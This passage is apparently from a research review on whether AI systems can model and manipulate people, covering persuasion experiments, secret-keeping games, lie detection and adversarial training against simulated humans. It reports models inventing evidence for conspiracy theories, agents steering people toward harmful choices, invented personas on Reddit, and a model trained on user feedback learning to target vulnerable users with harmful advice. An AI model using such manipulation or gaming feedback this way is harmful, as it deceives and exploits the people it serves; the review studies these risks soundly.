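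Both models were therefore much better than people at choosing what to disclose when they could see what the target knew and wanted, but worse than people when they had to find this out. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, showed a similar gap and scored about 70% in REVEALED. GPT-4o and two Llama models, which don't reason at length before answering, scored 20% or less even in REVEALED. Extended reasoning seems to help models a great deal in working out the effect of a disclosure, but it didn't lead them to collect the information they needed to do so.

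The human scores are low for an ability people are supposed to use all the time. They are also an average of two quite different groups, participants who never persuaded the target and participants who did so in every game. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions, and a player may have to track up to seventeen pieces of information. So 29% is a poor estimate of how well a motivated human manipulator would do.

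Oddly, people also did no better when they could see the answers. They may have dealt with the target in their usual way in both conditions, asking questions whose answers were already on the screen. They may also have found the extra information too much to take in. The 2026 study treats similar scores in the two conditions as a sign of planning theory of mind, but people who ignored the information in REVEALED would produce the same pattern. Better evidence that people were planning comes from HIDDEN, where their success rate rose from zero after the first message to 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models succeeded about as often after one message as after eight.

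### Not asking, and not waiting for the answer

The MindGames target plainly states its preferences and knowledge when asked. Because it gives no subtle signals to misread, a persuader that fails in the HIDDEN condition must have failed to ask, failed to use the answers, or revealed too much before getting them.

The transcripts mainly support the first and third. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while the models did so in 0% to 23%. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, while people disclosed 0.5. In about an eighth of HIDDEN games, o1-preview disclosed so much that the target found its own best option, and nothing could then change the target's choice. This almost never happened to o1-preview in REVEALED games.

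One of o1-preview's successful HIDDEN games shows how it could win without understanding the target. The model argued for A from the start. In its second message it conceded that C would boost public trust, apparently meaning this as a point in C's favour. But this target disliked public trust, so the concession turned the target against C. Three messages later, the model told the target it understood that "public trust is important to you". It didn't ask what the target cared about until its seventh message, after it had already won.

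Moore and colleagues changed the HIDDEN game to see what would help, running 20 games of each variant. Telling the models that they might want to ask questions did not improve their results. Showing o1-preview an example of a successful game raised its success rate to 60%. Another variant replaced free conversation with a menu of actions, so the model had to consider on every turn whether to ask about values, ask about knowledge or disclose a fact. With the menu, o1-preview won 80% of its games, about as many as when it could see everything.

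With only 20 games, a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Even 56% is far above the 10–20% of the ordinary game. The model could evidently collect the information and plan with it, but it rarely tried to in open conversation. This seems to be more a weakness of propensity than of capability. A fraudster could fix it by writing a similar menu, since the menu is part of the software around the model. But a human victim is unlikely to answer a list of questions as fully as the bot did, so the fix might not work in conversations with people.

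Every variant led GPT-4o and the Llama models to ask more questions, in some cases in every game, but they won no more often. They also did badly in REVEALED, so their obstacle was probably planning. DeepSeek-R1 fell in between, improving with the menu but not with the example game. The same low score in HIDDEN can therefore have different causes in different models, and the cause can't be identified from the score alone.

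Models can also fail to ask questions when nobody is an adversary. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave models a description of a robot's incomplete instructions and the plan its user had in mind, and had them work out what else the user wanted. The models did not tend to ask questions unprompted. A prompt that asked directly for the user's true goals did far worse than the alternative prompt. Models may simply tend to answer with whatever information they have been given, in which case their failure to ask questions in MindGames is weak evidence about how they represent other minds.

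The follow-up's results for o3 are harder to explain by a failure to ask. In HIDDEN, o3 made 4.7 appeals per game (requests for something the target knew or valued), not far below the human average of 6.1. The bigger difference was in what it gave away:

| Average per game | People, HIDDEN | o3, HIDDEN | People, REVEALED | o3, REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Disclosures | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

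People disclosed about two facts, the number the game requires, while o3 disclosed more than twice as many. By the formula for random play, a persuader who disclosed five facts at random would win 7.4% of the time, so o3's 6% win rate is about what it would have achieved by ignoring the answers to its questions.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal theory of mind and o3 has an associative one. In their account, o3 can match the target's stated preferences to the facts in front of it, but doesn't monitor whether it knows enough about the target to act. The second half of this account fits the disclosures well, but the first half goes beyond the data, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They list other possible causes, including limits in multi-step planning or in keeping track of who knows what, errors by the program that classified the messages, and a mismatch between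 o3's conversational habits and a target that never volunteers information.

The last of these deserves some weight, because real people do volunteer information. In two further experiments, where the targets were people instead of the bot, o3 persuaded better than humans did. That result raises the separate question of whether persuasion needs a model of the person.

OpenAI's o3 dates from April 2025 and o1-preview is older, so neither score should be taken to show what the strongest models can do now. In hide-and-seek experiments with the newer GPT-5.4, Xie and colleagues found a similar gap between using an opponent's beliefs and finding out what they are. But the model could not ask anyone questions in that game, so its failure was in inferring beliefs, which MindGames barely tests.

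### Working out what someone is hiding

A person who is hiding something won't answer a direct question about it, so an adversary also has to infer facts from what the person does say. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers two years of AISI's research on influence, with more than 80,000 participants. One AISI study used 5,060 conversations with people who had been told either to lie or to be honest. Human readers reportedly guessed the hidden fact 53% of the time. The best of 35 models was right about 57% of the time, and open models fine-tuned for the task were right up to 74% of the time.

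The chance level determines how impressive the first two figures are. If the fact had two equally likely values, guessing would score 50%, and neither the readers nor the best ordinary model did much better than that. If it had more possible values, both did considerably better than chance. The comparison between them doesn't depend on the chance level. The best ordinary model scored about four points higher than the readers, but some of that lead may be luck, because it was selected as the top scorer among 35 models. If every model judged all 5,060 conversations, that luck would account for only a point or two.

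The fine-tuned models' score matters more, because a model can reach 74% only if the conversations contain enough clues. People were therefore revealing a good deal that other people failed to notice. Models without fine-tuning missed most of it too. They failed to infer it from the clues, and training on similar conversations corrected much of that failure.

It is less clear whether the fine-tuned models learned something general about how people hide facts or only how volunteers write when an experimenter tells them to lie. The latter could be of little use against someone with a real secret. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with detectors trained on lies told by language models. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, the trained detectors barely beat models that were only given a prompt, and larger prompted models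 often did better. Human lies may differ, but this result is a reason not to assume that the 74% would hold elsewhere.

The study tests inference but not planning. A model reading a finished conversation can't choose the next question, set a trap or use the fact it infers. Its task is similar to part of the HIDDEN condition in MindGames, but the clues are harder and it can't ask for better ones. A system that combined the fine-tuned models' inference with o1-preview's performance in REVEALED would have both parts of the ability, but these studies tested them in different models and on different tasks.

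Games with secret roles require players to find out what others believe and to use it. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 social games against one another, with each game's rules deciding who won. In six of the games, a minority of players hide their role from the rest. The smallest models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) mostly did no better than chance at voting for the hidden opponents. These models fail first at inferring who their opponents are, and better planning could hardly make up for that.

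Larger models did better, but a model's skill at finding out what others were hiding didn't always match its skill at hiding things itself. In Resistance, players form teams for missions that hidden spies try to sabotage. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at playing against the spies, partly because it kept them off the teams it proposed, but it was only average as a spy. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, was also middling as a spy but was the worst of the ten at catching them. A single score for "social intelligence" or adversarial modelling would hide these differences.

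SocialGym also provides some support for question-and-answer tests. Models that scored well on ToMBench and FANToM, two written tests of what people in a story or conversation know and believe, tended to win more hidden-role games. The rank correlations were 0.90 and 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings. General ability could explain most of this, since MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.81. Performance in other kinds of game was much less closely related to theory-of-mind scores. In one bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half the tokens. Written tests are therefore somewhat useful for predicting how models play when roles are hidden, but of little use for predicting whether they will let an opponent take advantage of them.

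### Keeping a secret

An adversary who has found out what a person believes still has to control what that person learns in return. The party game Chameleon tests this. All the players except one, the Chameleon, know a secret word. Each gives a clue to show that they know it, and the group tries to identify the Chameleon, who is trying to guess the word. A good clue is meaningful to players who know the word but reveals little to the Chameleon, so a player has to predict how both will interpret it.

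*Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (Center for Autonomy at UT Austin, 2025) reports that language models playing the Chameleon guessed the secret word about 87% of the time, while models that had to protect the word often revealed too much. The researchers, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu, interpret this as a strength in inferring hidden information and a weakness in withholding it. But the guessers were working from other models' careless clues, so 87% probably overstates how well they would do against people who gave better clues.

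Half the models that He and colleagues tested gave away their side's secret in Chameleon and in Spyfall, a similar game about a secret location. The stronger models kept the secret word out of their clues, as the game requires, but often said it in the discussion that followed. They seem to have followed the rule for clues without keeping in mind its purpose, which was to hide the word from the Chameleon, who also heard the discussion.

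Across the ten models, secret-keeping correlated strongly with scores on the written test FANToM (0.85 in Chameleon and 0.91 in Spyfall), but less with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning (0.34 to 0.51). So keeping a secret seems to draw on tracking who knows what. With only ten models, most of them small, the exact figures could easily change.

More capable models also leak secrets. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and had them write a story. A guesser then chose between two possible secrets, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

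| Model that wrote the stories | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% |

When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus 4.6 avoided the word but wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens above the Atlantic. When it was "violin", Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a character who finds an old stringed instrument, picks up a bow and plays a note.

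These leaks could be failures of planning, in which the model doesn't work out what a reader will conclude from a staircase and a lens. They are not failures to infer a person's beliefs or to ask about them, because the models had all the information they needed and there was nobody to question. The leaks could also have a simpler cause, which is that a word in the prompt makes related words more likely in the output, so a model told to avoid a subject may drift towards it. Opus 4.6 would presumably have recognised the lighthouse at once in somebody else's story. If so, it could predict what a reader would conclude but didn't apply that prediction to its own writing.

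Either way, the leaks would put an adversary at a disadvantage. A negotiator whose emails keep returning to the price it is trying to conceal is easy to exploit. But the experiment's task was unusually hard because the story had no purpose of its own to keep it on another subject, so a model with a cover story to tell might leak less.

### Making lies sound true and truths sound false

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compared how well people and a language model could rewrite statements to fool a classifier trained to tell truthful statements from deceptive ones. The model was better and more efficient than people at making deceptive statements look truthful. But it almost entirely failed to make truthful statements look deceptive, which people managed more often.

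When the people wanted to seem deceptive, they added the cues that theories of deception associate with lying, and they did the reverse when they wanted to seem honest. The paper takes this as evidence that they held accurate beliefs about what makes a statement sound like a lie. It attributes the model's failure to a lack of real cues to deception and to alignment training, which pushes a model to be helpful and honest and so leads it to "default to the truth".

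Honesty training can't be the whole explanation, because the same model was good at disguising lies. A simpler possibility is that the classifier happens to rate the model's normal writing as truthful. The model would then do well when asked to sound honest and badly when asked to sound dishonest, without predicting how the classifier would rate its text. If so, its success is no better evidence for adversarial modelling than its failure is against it. The people's rewrites are better evidence of adversarial modelling, because they changed when the goal changed.

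The model failed at the task that is less useful in practice, making an honest account sound false. Doing so could help someone discredit a witness, but most fraud depends on making false accounts sound true, and a writing style that does this by default would help a fraudster. However, the experiment tested whether the model could fool a program, and people may not be fooled by the same things.

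Two other sources report that models deceive better than people do. One is Gausen's 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, on experiments with nearly 100,000 participants. The other, *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), had language models play Mafia, in which a few players secretly work against the rest, and compared the transcripts with those of human games. A language model used as a detector identified the mafia less often in the models' games than in the human ones, though it beat chance in both. The researchers rejected the explanation that the models' long-winded messages had overwhelmed the detector, because it did better when it had more of the transcript.

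They conclude that models deceive better than people. But the detector's accuracy also depends on the innocent players. If every player is a language model with the same even, wordy manner, the innocent ones may sound no different from the mafia, who would then be hard to find even if none of them lied well. Human players differ more from one another and may show that they are nervous.

The models' success at Mafia is compatible with their leaks in Chameleon. To hide a role in Mafia, a player needs to sound like everyone else, which a language model does easily and with little modeling of any particular listener. To protect a secret word in Chameleon, a player has to keep estimating what one listener has already worked out, and a single careless sentence can give the word away. We would expect both results from systems that are good at sounding right to people in general but poor at keeping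 track of what one opponent knows.

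## Whether persuading people requires a model of them

In conversation, AI now changes people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. This may suggest that it understands the people it talks to, as we would conclude about a salesperson who outsold everyone else. If so, that matters more than a failure at hide-and-seek, because most adversaries want to change what people believe and do.

However, a persuader can succeed with an approach that works on most people, just as a machine that always plays paper in rock-paper-scissors can beat an opponent it has no information about. To judge whether an AI's success at persuasion shows that it models people, we need to know what makes it persuasive and whether that depends on facts about the individual.

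### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence for AI's advantage comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with either a person or a language model, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had.

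The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The models' lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public.

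In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told Claude to use the same strategy with everyone, which was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

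When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

### More information, faster

The models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

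The limits cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

Making more claims might persuade better because each one adds a little, or because a long list looks like a strong case. It also makes it more likely that one claim will appeal to the listener, which would make a model of the listener less necessary. Suppose each claim independently has a 3% chance of changing a particular person's mind. Twelve claims would then succeed about 31% of the time, and 37 claims about 68%. A persuader who understood the person could choose the right claim at the start, but one who can easily produce 37 claims has less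 need to.

The slower AI also seemed more human to participants, which may itself have affected the results. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies rated AI as harder to persuade, and many thought it had no real opinion to change, so they may have seen little point in arguing. A 294-word reply that arrives within a second is a strong hint that the writer is a machine. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from people's assumptions about AI, and that would also require no understanding of the individual.

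None of this shows that the models lacked such an understanding. At equal speed and length, the AI did as well as some of the world's best debaters. If the debaters succeeded by reading their partners, the AI may have done the same. But some evidence suggests that people's persuasiveness did not come from reading their partners. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, though, so this is not a controlled comparison.

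### How much personalisation adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested personalisation directly. In the study, 76,977 British participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' training, their instructions and the information they received about each participant.

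| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies with a trained predictor, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting replies with a trained predictor, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Using ten times as much computation in training (estimate) | 1.59 |
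| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |

Personalisation had the smallest effect. The researchers tried putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuning models on personalised conversations, and giving personal data to the predictor that selected replies. No method added more than one point. Telling models to use facts made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did. Some strategies that pay more attention to the listener, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

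This is good evidence that a file on someone's background and opinions adds little to a persuasive argument about politics, but it doesn't show that modelling the person is useless. Much of the file listed details such as age, gender and party, and Binz and colleagues found that such details barely help a model predict an individual's choices. The models without the file could still read everything the participant wrote during the conversation, so the comparison doesn't measure how much that helped them.

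A model can respond to the person in a conversation but not in a fixed message. The conversations also contained much more text, averaging seven turns compared with a single 200-word message, so the extra text could explain some or all of their advantage. A fairer comparison would give everyone the same amount of text and vary only whether the model could see the person's replies.

### A predictor trained on changes of mind

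The trained predictor in the 2025 study comes close to the formula for adversarial modelling. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, a language model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The system therefore combined a predictor with a search, though it searched only one reply ahead, and it chose replies to change the person's opinion whether or not the change benefited them.

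Adding the predictor to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect. These results fit Maloo's argument that models learn more from how people respond to moves than from examples of good moves.

What the predictor learned about people is less clear. It may have learned that people in general respond to facts, since it favoured replies with more claims. But using it added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. Elsewhere in the study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of added persuasion, so the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough because it relies on a comparison of different prompts, and the relationship may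 differ for these models.

The rest of the gain could have come from arguments that were more persuasive to any listener or from arguments suited to the particular listener. The predictor's input included what the person had written, so it had the information to tailor its choices to that person. The experiment does not show whether it used that information.

### When o3 had to persuade people

The 2026 follow-up to MindGames offers a more direct comparison, because Moore and colleagues tested the same model on a target that required a plan and on targets that did not. OpenAI's o3 had persuaded the rational bot in only 6% of games when o3 had to find out what the bot knew and valued. In the second experiment, people replaced the bot and received a bonus for choosing well according to values the researchers assigned them. In the third, people acted on their own values, which the researchers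 estimated from a survey.

| Target and condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with assigned values, HIDDEN | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values, REVEALED | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values, HIDDEN | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values, REVEALED | 54% | 94% |

o3 did significantly better than the human persuaders only in the REVEALED condition. But its success in HIDDEN was far above what it had achieved against the bot, and it did not get there by asking more questions. With the bot it had asked about knowledge or values 4.7 times per game in HIDDEN, but with people in the second experiment it asked only 0.4 times, while disclosing 4.4 facts.

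Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen if given the same facts as the human targets in the second experiment. In HIDDEN, it would have chosen o3's preferred proposal in 2% of games, whereas people chose it in 51%. For human persuaders, the figures were 2% and 34%. Both o3 and the human persuaders therefore succeeded mostly in ways that would not have worked on the bot. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion does not require planning theory of mind.

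Part of the gap comes from ties, in which the bot always kept its earlier choice, while a person could agree to the persuader's choice with no apparent loss. People also volunteered information that the bot would not have revealed. One person asked which option would "maximize environmental benefits". A persuader who answers that question responds to the person's values without having asked about them, so counting questions underestimates how much o3 could learn.

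The persuader's success also did not usually come at the target's expense. In almost every game of the second experiment, the human targets' choices were worth at least as much to them as the bot's would have been, and in 19% of games they were worth more. Some games had a proposal that was better for both players than the target's first choice. The results therefore show that o3 can persuade people to choose an option, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can exploit them.

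The results for people with their own values do suggest that o3 can use knowledge of an individual. It succeeded in 94% of games when it could see the target's survey answers and 43% when it couldn't, a far larger difference than personalisation made in the 2025 study. One explanation is that the game gave o3 exactly the facts that determined the target's choice, while age and party only weakly predict which argument will work. But the percentages come from only 18 and 23 games, and the difference is not significant under looser rules for excluding games. The researchers had excluded more than half of all games, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the values assigned to or estimated for them.

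### When the aim conflicts with the person's interests

Convincing someone of a falsehood is a better test of adversarial modelling than debating policy with them, because a participant in a policy debate may lose nothing by changing their mind. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against each participant's theory. Another AI model fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false.

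A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points. Among newer models with permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

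Because every conversation opened with the participant's own description of the theory, the models had some information about each person. But Costello and colleagues had no group in which the model argued from a standard script, so they could not measure whether fitting the argument to the person helped. They attribute the models' success mainly to large amounts of apparent evidence, which people cannot check during a conversation.

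Another of their results does suggest some skill at predicting readers in general. When they instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still increased belief by 4.6 points, partly by selecting true facts and leaving out context. To mislead someone with true statements, a writer has to choose facts from which the reader will draw the wrong conclusion. However, GPT-4o may have learned this method from people who promote conspiracy theories, since they often argue this way and their writing is widely available.

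An adversary who could predict how easily each person is moved might gain more by choosing its victims than by tailoring its arguments. The study's researchers also estimated how much a person's final belief would differ depending on which side the AI took. The difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to move, and frequent AI users were harder to move. The models in the study, however, could not choose whom to talk to.

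Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to testing the full definition. They had 233 participants talk with GPT-4o about hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The manipulative agents had a hidden instruction to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option. They also had the participant's personality test scores and an instruction to reason about the person's beliefs, desires, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply.

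In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with the manipulative agents. The figure for a neutral agent was 28% according to the paper's results and 36% according to its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched in about 42% of cases with the manipulative agents and about 13% with the neutral agent. An agent that also had a list of established manipulation tactics did no better than one without it.

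These agents had what they needed to model the individual, but the experiment does not show that doing so made a difference. Sabour and colleagues did not test a manipulative agent without the personality scores or the instruction to reason about the person's mind. Such an agent might have done just as well by confidently recommending the wrong product, because the products had no names and participants knew only what was in the descriptions. The agent with the list did adapt its tactics to the situation, using urgency more often for purchases and flattering or pleasing the participant more often in emotional scenarios, but this does not show that it adapted them to the person.

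### The lack of visible effects in the world

If AI could read and exploit individuals better than experts can, we might expect to see the effects outside the laboratory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use systems that out-persuade experts in studies, yet there is no evidence that these systems have succeeded in the world. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...* (Linch, 2026) gives more weight to this apparent lack of impact than to the experiments, and places AI's broader persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

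The experiments guaranteed an audience, though, by paying participants to talk about politics for several minutes, which few people would do unpaid with an unknown chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon also cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. A saving of that size might not visibly change an election, even if the models are very persuasive.

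The lack of visible effects is therefore weak evidence about whether machine learning systems can model people. It counts somewhat against the strongest claims, because a system that modeled individuals very well should also be better at getting their attention. But people also ignore messages because they are busy, and platforms block many accounts, however well the sender models the recipient.

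A model has also persuaded people outside the laboratory in at least one case. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, whereas GPT-4o had ranked at about the 78th in an earlier OpenAI test in which contractors rated its arguments. The model also invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which suggests that it could predict what would make a speaker credible on a given subject. But people on this forum had already asked to hear opposing views, so the experiment did not test whether the model could win anyone's attention.

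### The grades the evidence supports

The persuasion experiments are clear evidence of the lowest of the four grades of adversarial modelling, which exploits tendencies that most people share. Models change minds by supplying many claims, and this works for false conclusions as well as true ones. Even at this grade, people did some of the modelling. In the 2026 experiments on opinions, the researchers told the models to argue with facts because the 2025 study had found that strategy most effective. The trained predictor is better evidence of modelling by the system, because it used data to learn which replies would change people's opinions.

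Evidence for the next grade, fitting the action to one person, is much weaker. Personalisation had a small but real effect in the 2025 study, and o3 seemed to do better with information about what its targets valued. Models may also adapt to a person during a conversation, but these experiments do not separate adaptation from the effect of supplying more text. Persuasion doesn't require a model of the individual, so success at it can't show whether a system has one.

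The experiments provide no good evidence for the highest grade, in which the system takes into account the person's own model of it. Most participants had little reason to suspect their partner of working against them, though some in the study by Sabour and colleagues became suspicious anyway. In the financial scenarios, 13% of participants who talked to the basic manipulative agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those who talked to the agent with the list of tactics. The list made the agent more conspicuous but no more effective. An adversary that tracked what people thought of it would have had a reason to use those tactics less.

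## Whether dedicated training produces the ability

Developers trained most of the systems discussed so far to predict text and to be helpful, which gave them little practice at outwitting people. Maloo thinks this explains their failures. If so, training that rewards a system for predicting and influencing people should produce the ability without a new architecture. Several groups have tried such training, and a few have tested the resulting systems on people.

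### Practising on an imitation of people

The most direct demonstration involved no language at all. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, began with records of people doing simple tasks under ordinary conditions. They trained a recurrent neural network to imitate these people. Such a network takes in events one at a time and keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far. Training minimised

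L(Θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log π_t^n(a_t^n)

where Θ is the set of the network's adjustable numbers, a_t^n is the choice that person n made on trial t, and π_t^n(a_t^n) is the probability the network gave to that choice. The more probable the network makes people's actual choices, the lower L becomes. The result is a *surrogate human model*, a stand-in for people on which another system can practise.

The researchers then froze the surrogate and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, rewarding it whenever the surrogate behaved as they wanted. The trained adversary then faced new people. In two of the three tasks, the surrogate kept running in the background, making no choices but updating its internal state after each of the person's moves. The adversary used this state to choose its next move. In the formula for adversarial modelling, the surrogate supplies P, h is its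 internal state, U is the adversary's reward, and the search takes place in advance, during training.

### Three tasks

In the choice task, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw a smiley face if the pick had earned them a cent. Before each pick, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to make the person prefer one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. In simulated games, it put rewards on the target when the player was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that one. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded pick of the other square, so the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to the turns right after such picks.

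In the reaction task, people saw 350 shapes, 90% of them of one kind. They had to press the space bar for the common kind and not press it for the rare kind. To cause mistakes, the adversary controlled when the rare shapes appeared, but it received no information about the individual. It spread the rare shapes across the task but put more of them near the end, where people in the training data had made more errors.

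In the trust game, a person receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can give any part of them to a partner. The experimenters triple the amount given, and the partner decides how much to give back. Playing as the partner, one adversary learned to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two players' totals equal. The first gave back a lot in the early rounds, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round.

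| Task | People the surrogate imitated | People who faced the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 484 | 157 | Picked the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for no preference |
| Reaction | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random |
| Trust, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |
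| Trust, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Gap between the players' earnings was significantly smaller than with a random partner |

The adversaries therefore worked on new participants. The effect in the reaction task was modest, at about 23% more errors, but the adversary had almost no control over that task. The trust game had the clearest conflict of interest, because the person did not get back any units the selfish adversary kept. The conflict in the choice task was only partial, because a person steered towards the target still collected the rewards there.

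### What these results establish

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the choice task against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. It steered Q-learning to the target 73% of the time, but steered the human surrogate there only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on the human surrogate steered Q-learning to the target only 55% of the time. Each adversary had therefore learned something specific about how its own kind of opponent learns.

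The networks needed no new architecture. According to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, the surrogates had between three and ten recurrent units, which is tiny by current standards. All the weights stayed fixed while people played, so the system kept track of each person only through the surrogate's changing internal state. Transformers have a different architecture, but they can compute a similar running summary from the text in their context. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the general claim that a frozen network cannot adapt to the person it is interacting with.

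It is less clear how much the system gained from tracking individuals, because Dezfouli and colleagues did not run the choice task with an adversary that couldn't see the person's picks. Some of the 20-point effect may have come from a reward schedule that would have worked on most people.

The trust game comes closest to the highest grade of adversarial modelling, since investors have to guess whether their partner will cheat, and the partner's early generosity changes that guess. But people in the training data invested more after a large repayment, and the network could exploit this pattern without representing what the investor believes.

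None of the tasks resembles open conversation. The adversary had four possible actions on each turn of the choice task and five in the trust game, whereas even a short message can take more forms than any experiment could try. Hundreds of people had done each task from the same starting point, which gave the surrogate many comparable examples, but conversations usually soon diverge. Participants earned 40 cents plus a cent for each reward or unit, so few had much reason to be on their guard.

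People also differ in how easily such a system can steer them. *Attractor Inversion*, a later study of the choice and reaction tasks by George, Iyer and colleagues, found that people's behaviour before any manipulation predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of 0.60 in absolute value. The 36% who resisted had shown almost no preference between the options at the start. An adversary could therefore use ordinary behavioural records to choose its victims in advance.

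### Language models trained on simulated people

Researchers have since applied the same idea to conversation, with language models playing the people. In an early example, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one therapy-like setting, only 2% of the users would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and appropriate advice to the rest.

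Before training, the model showed almost no problematic behaviour in this setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, carried over to related situations and often spread to quite different ones. To confirm that the model was responding to the person, the researchers used the right kind of test for adversarial modelling. They gave the model two descriptions of a user that differed only in character traits, and its advice changed in the direction that served the reward.

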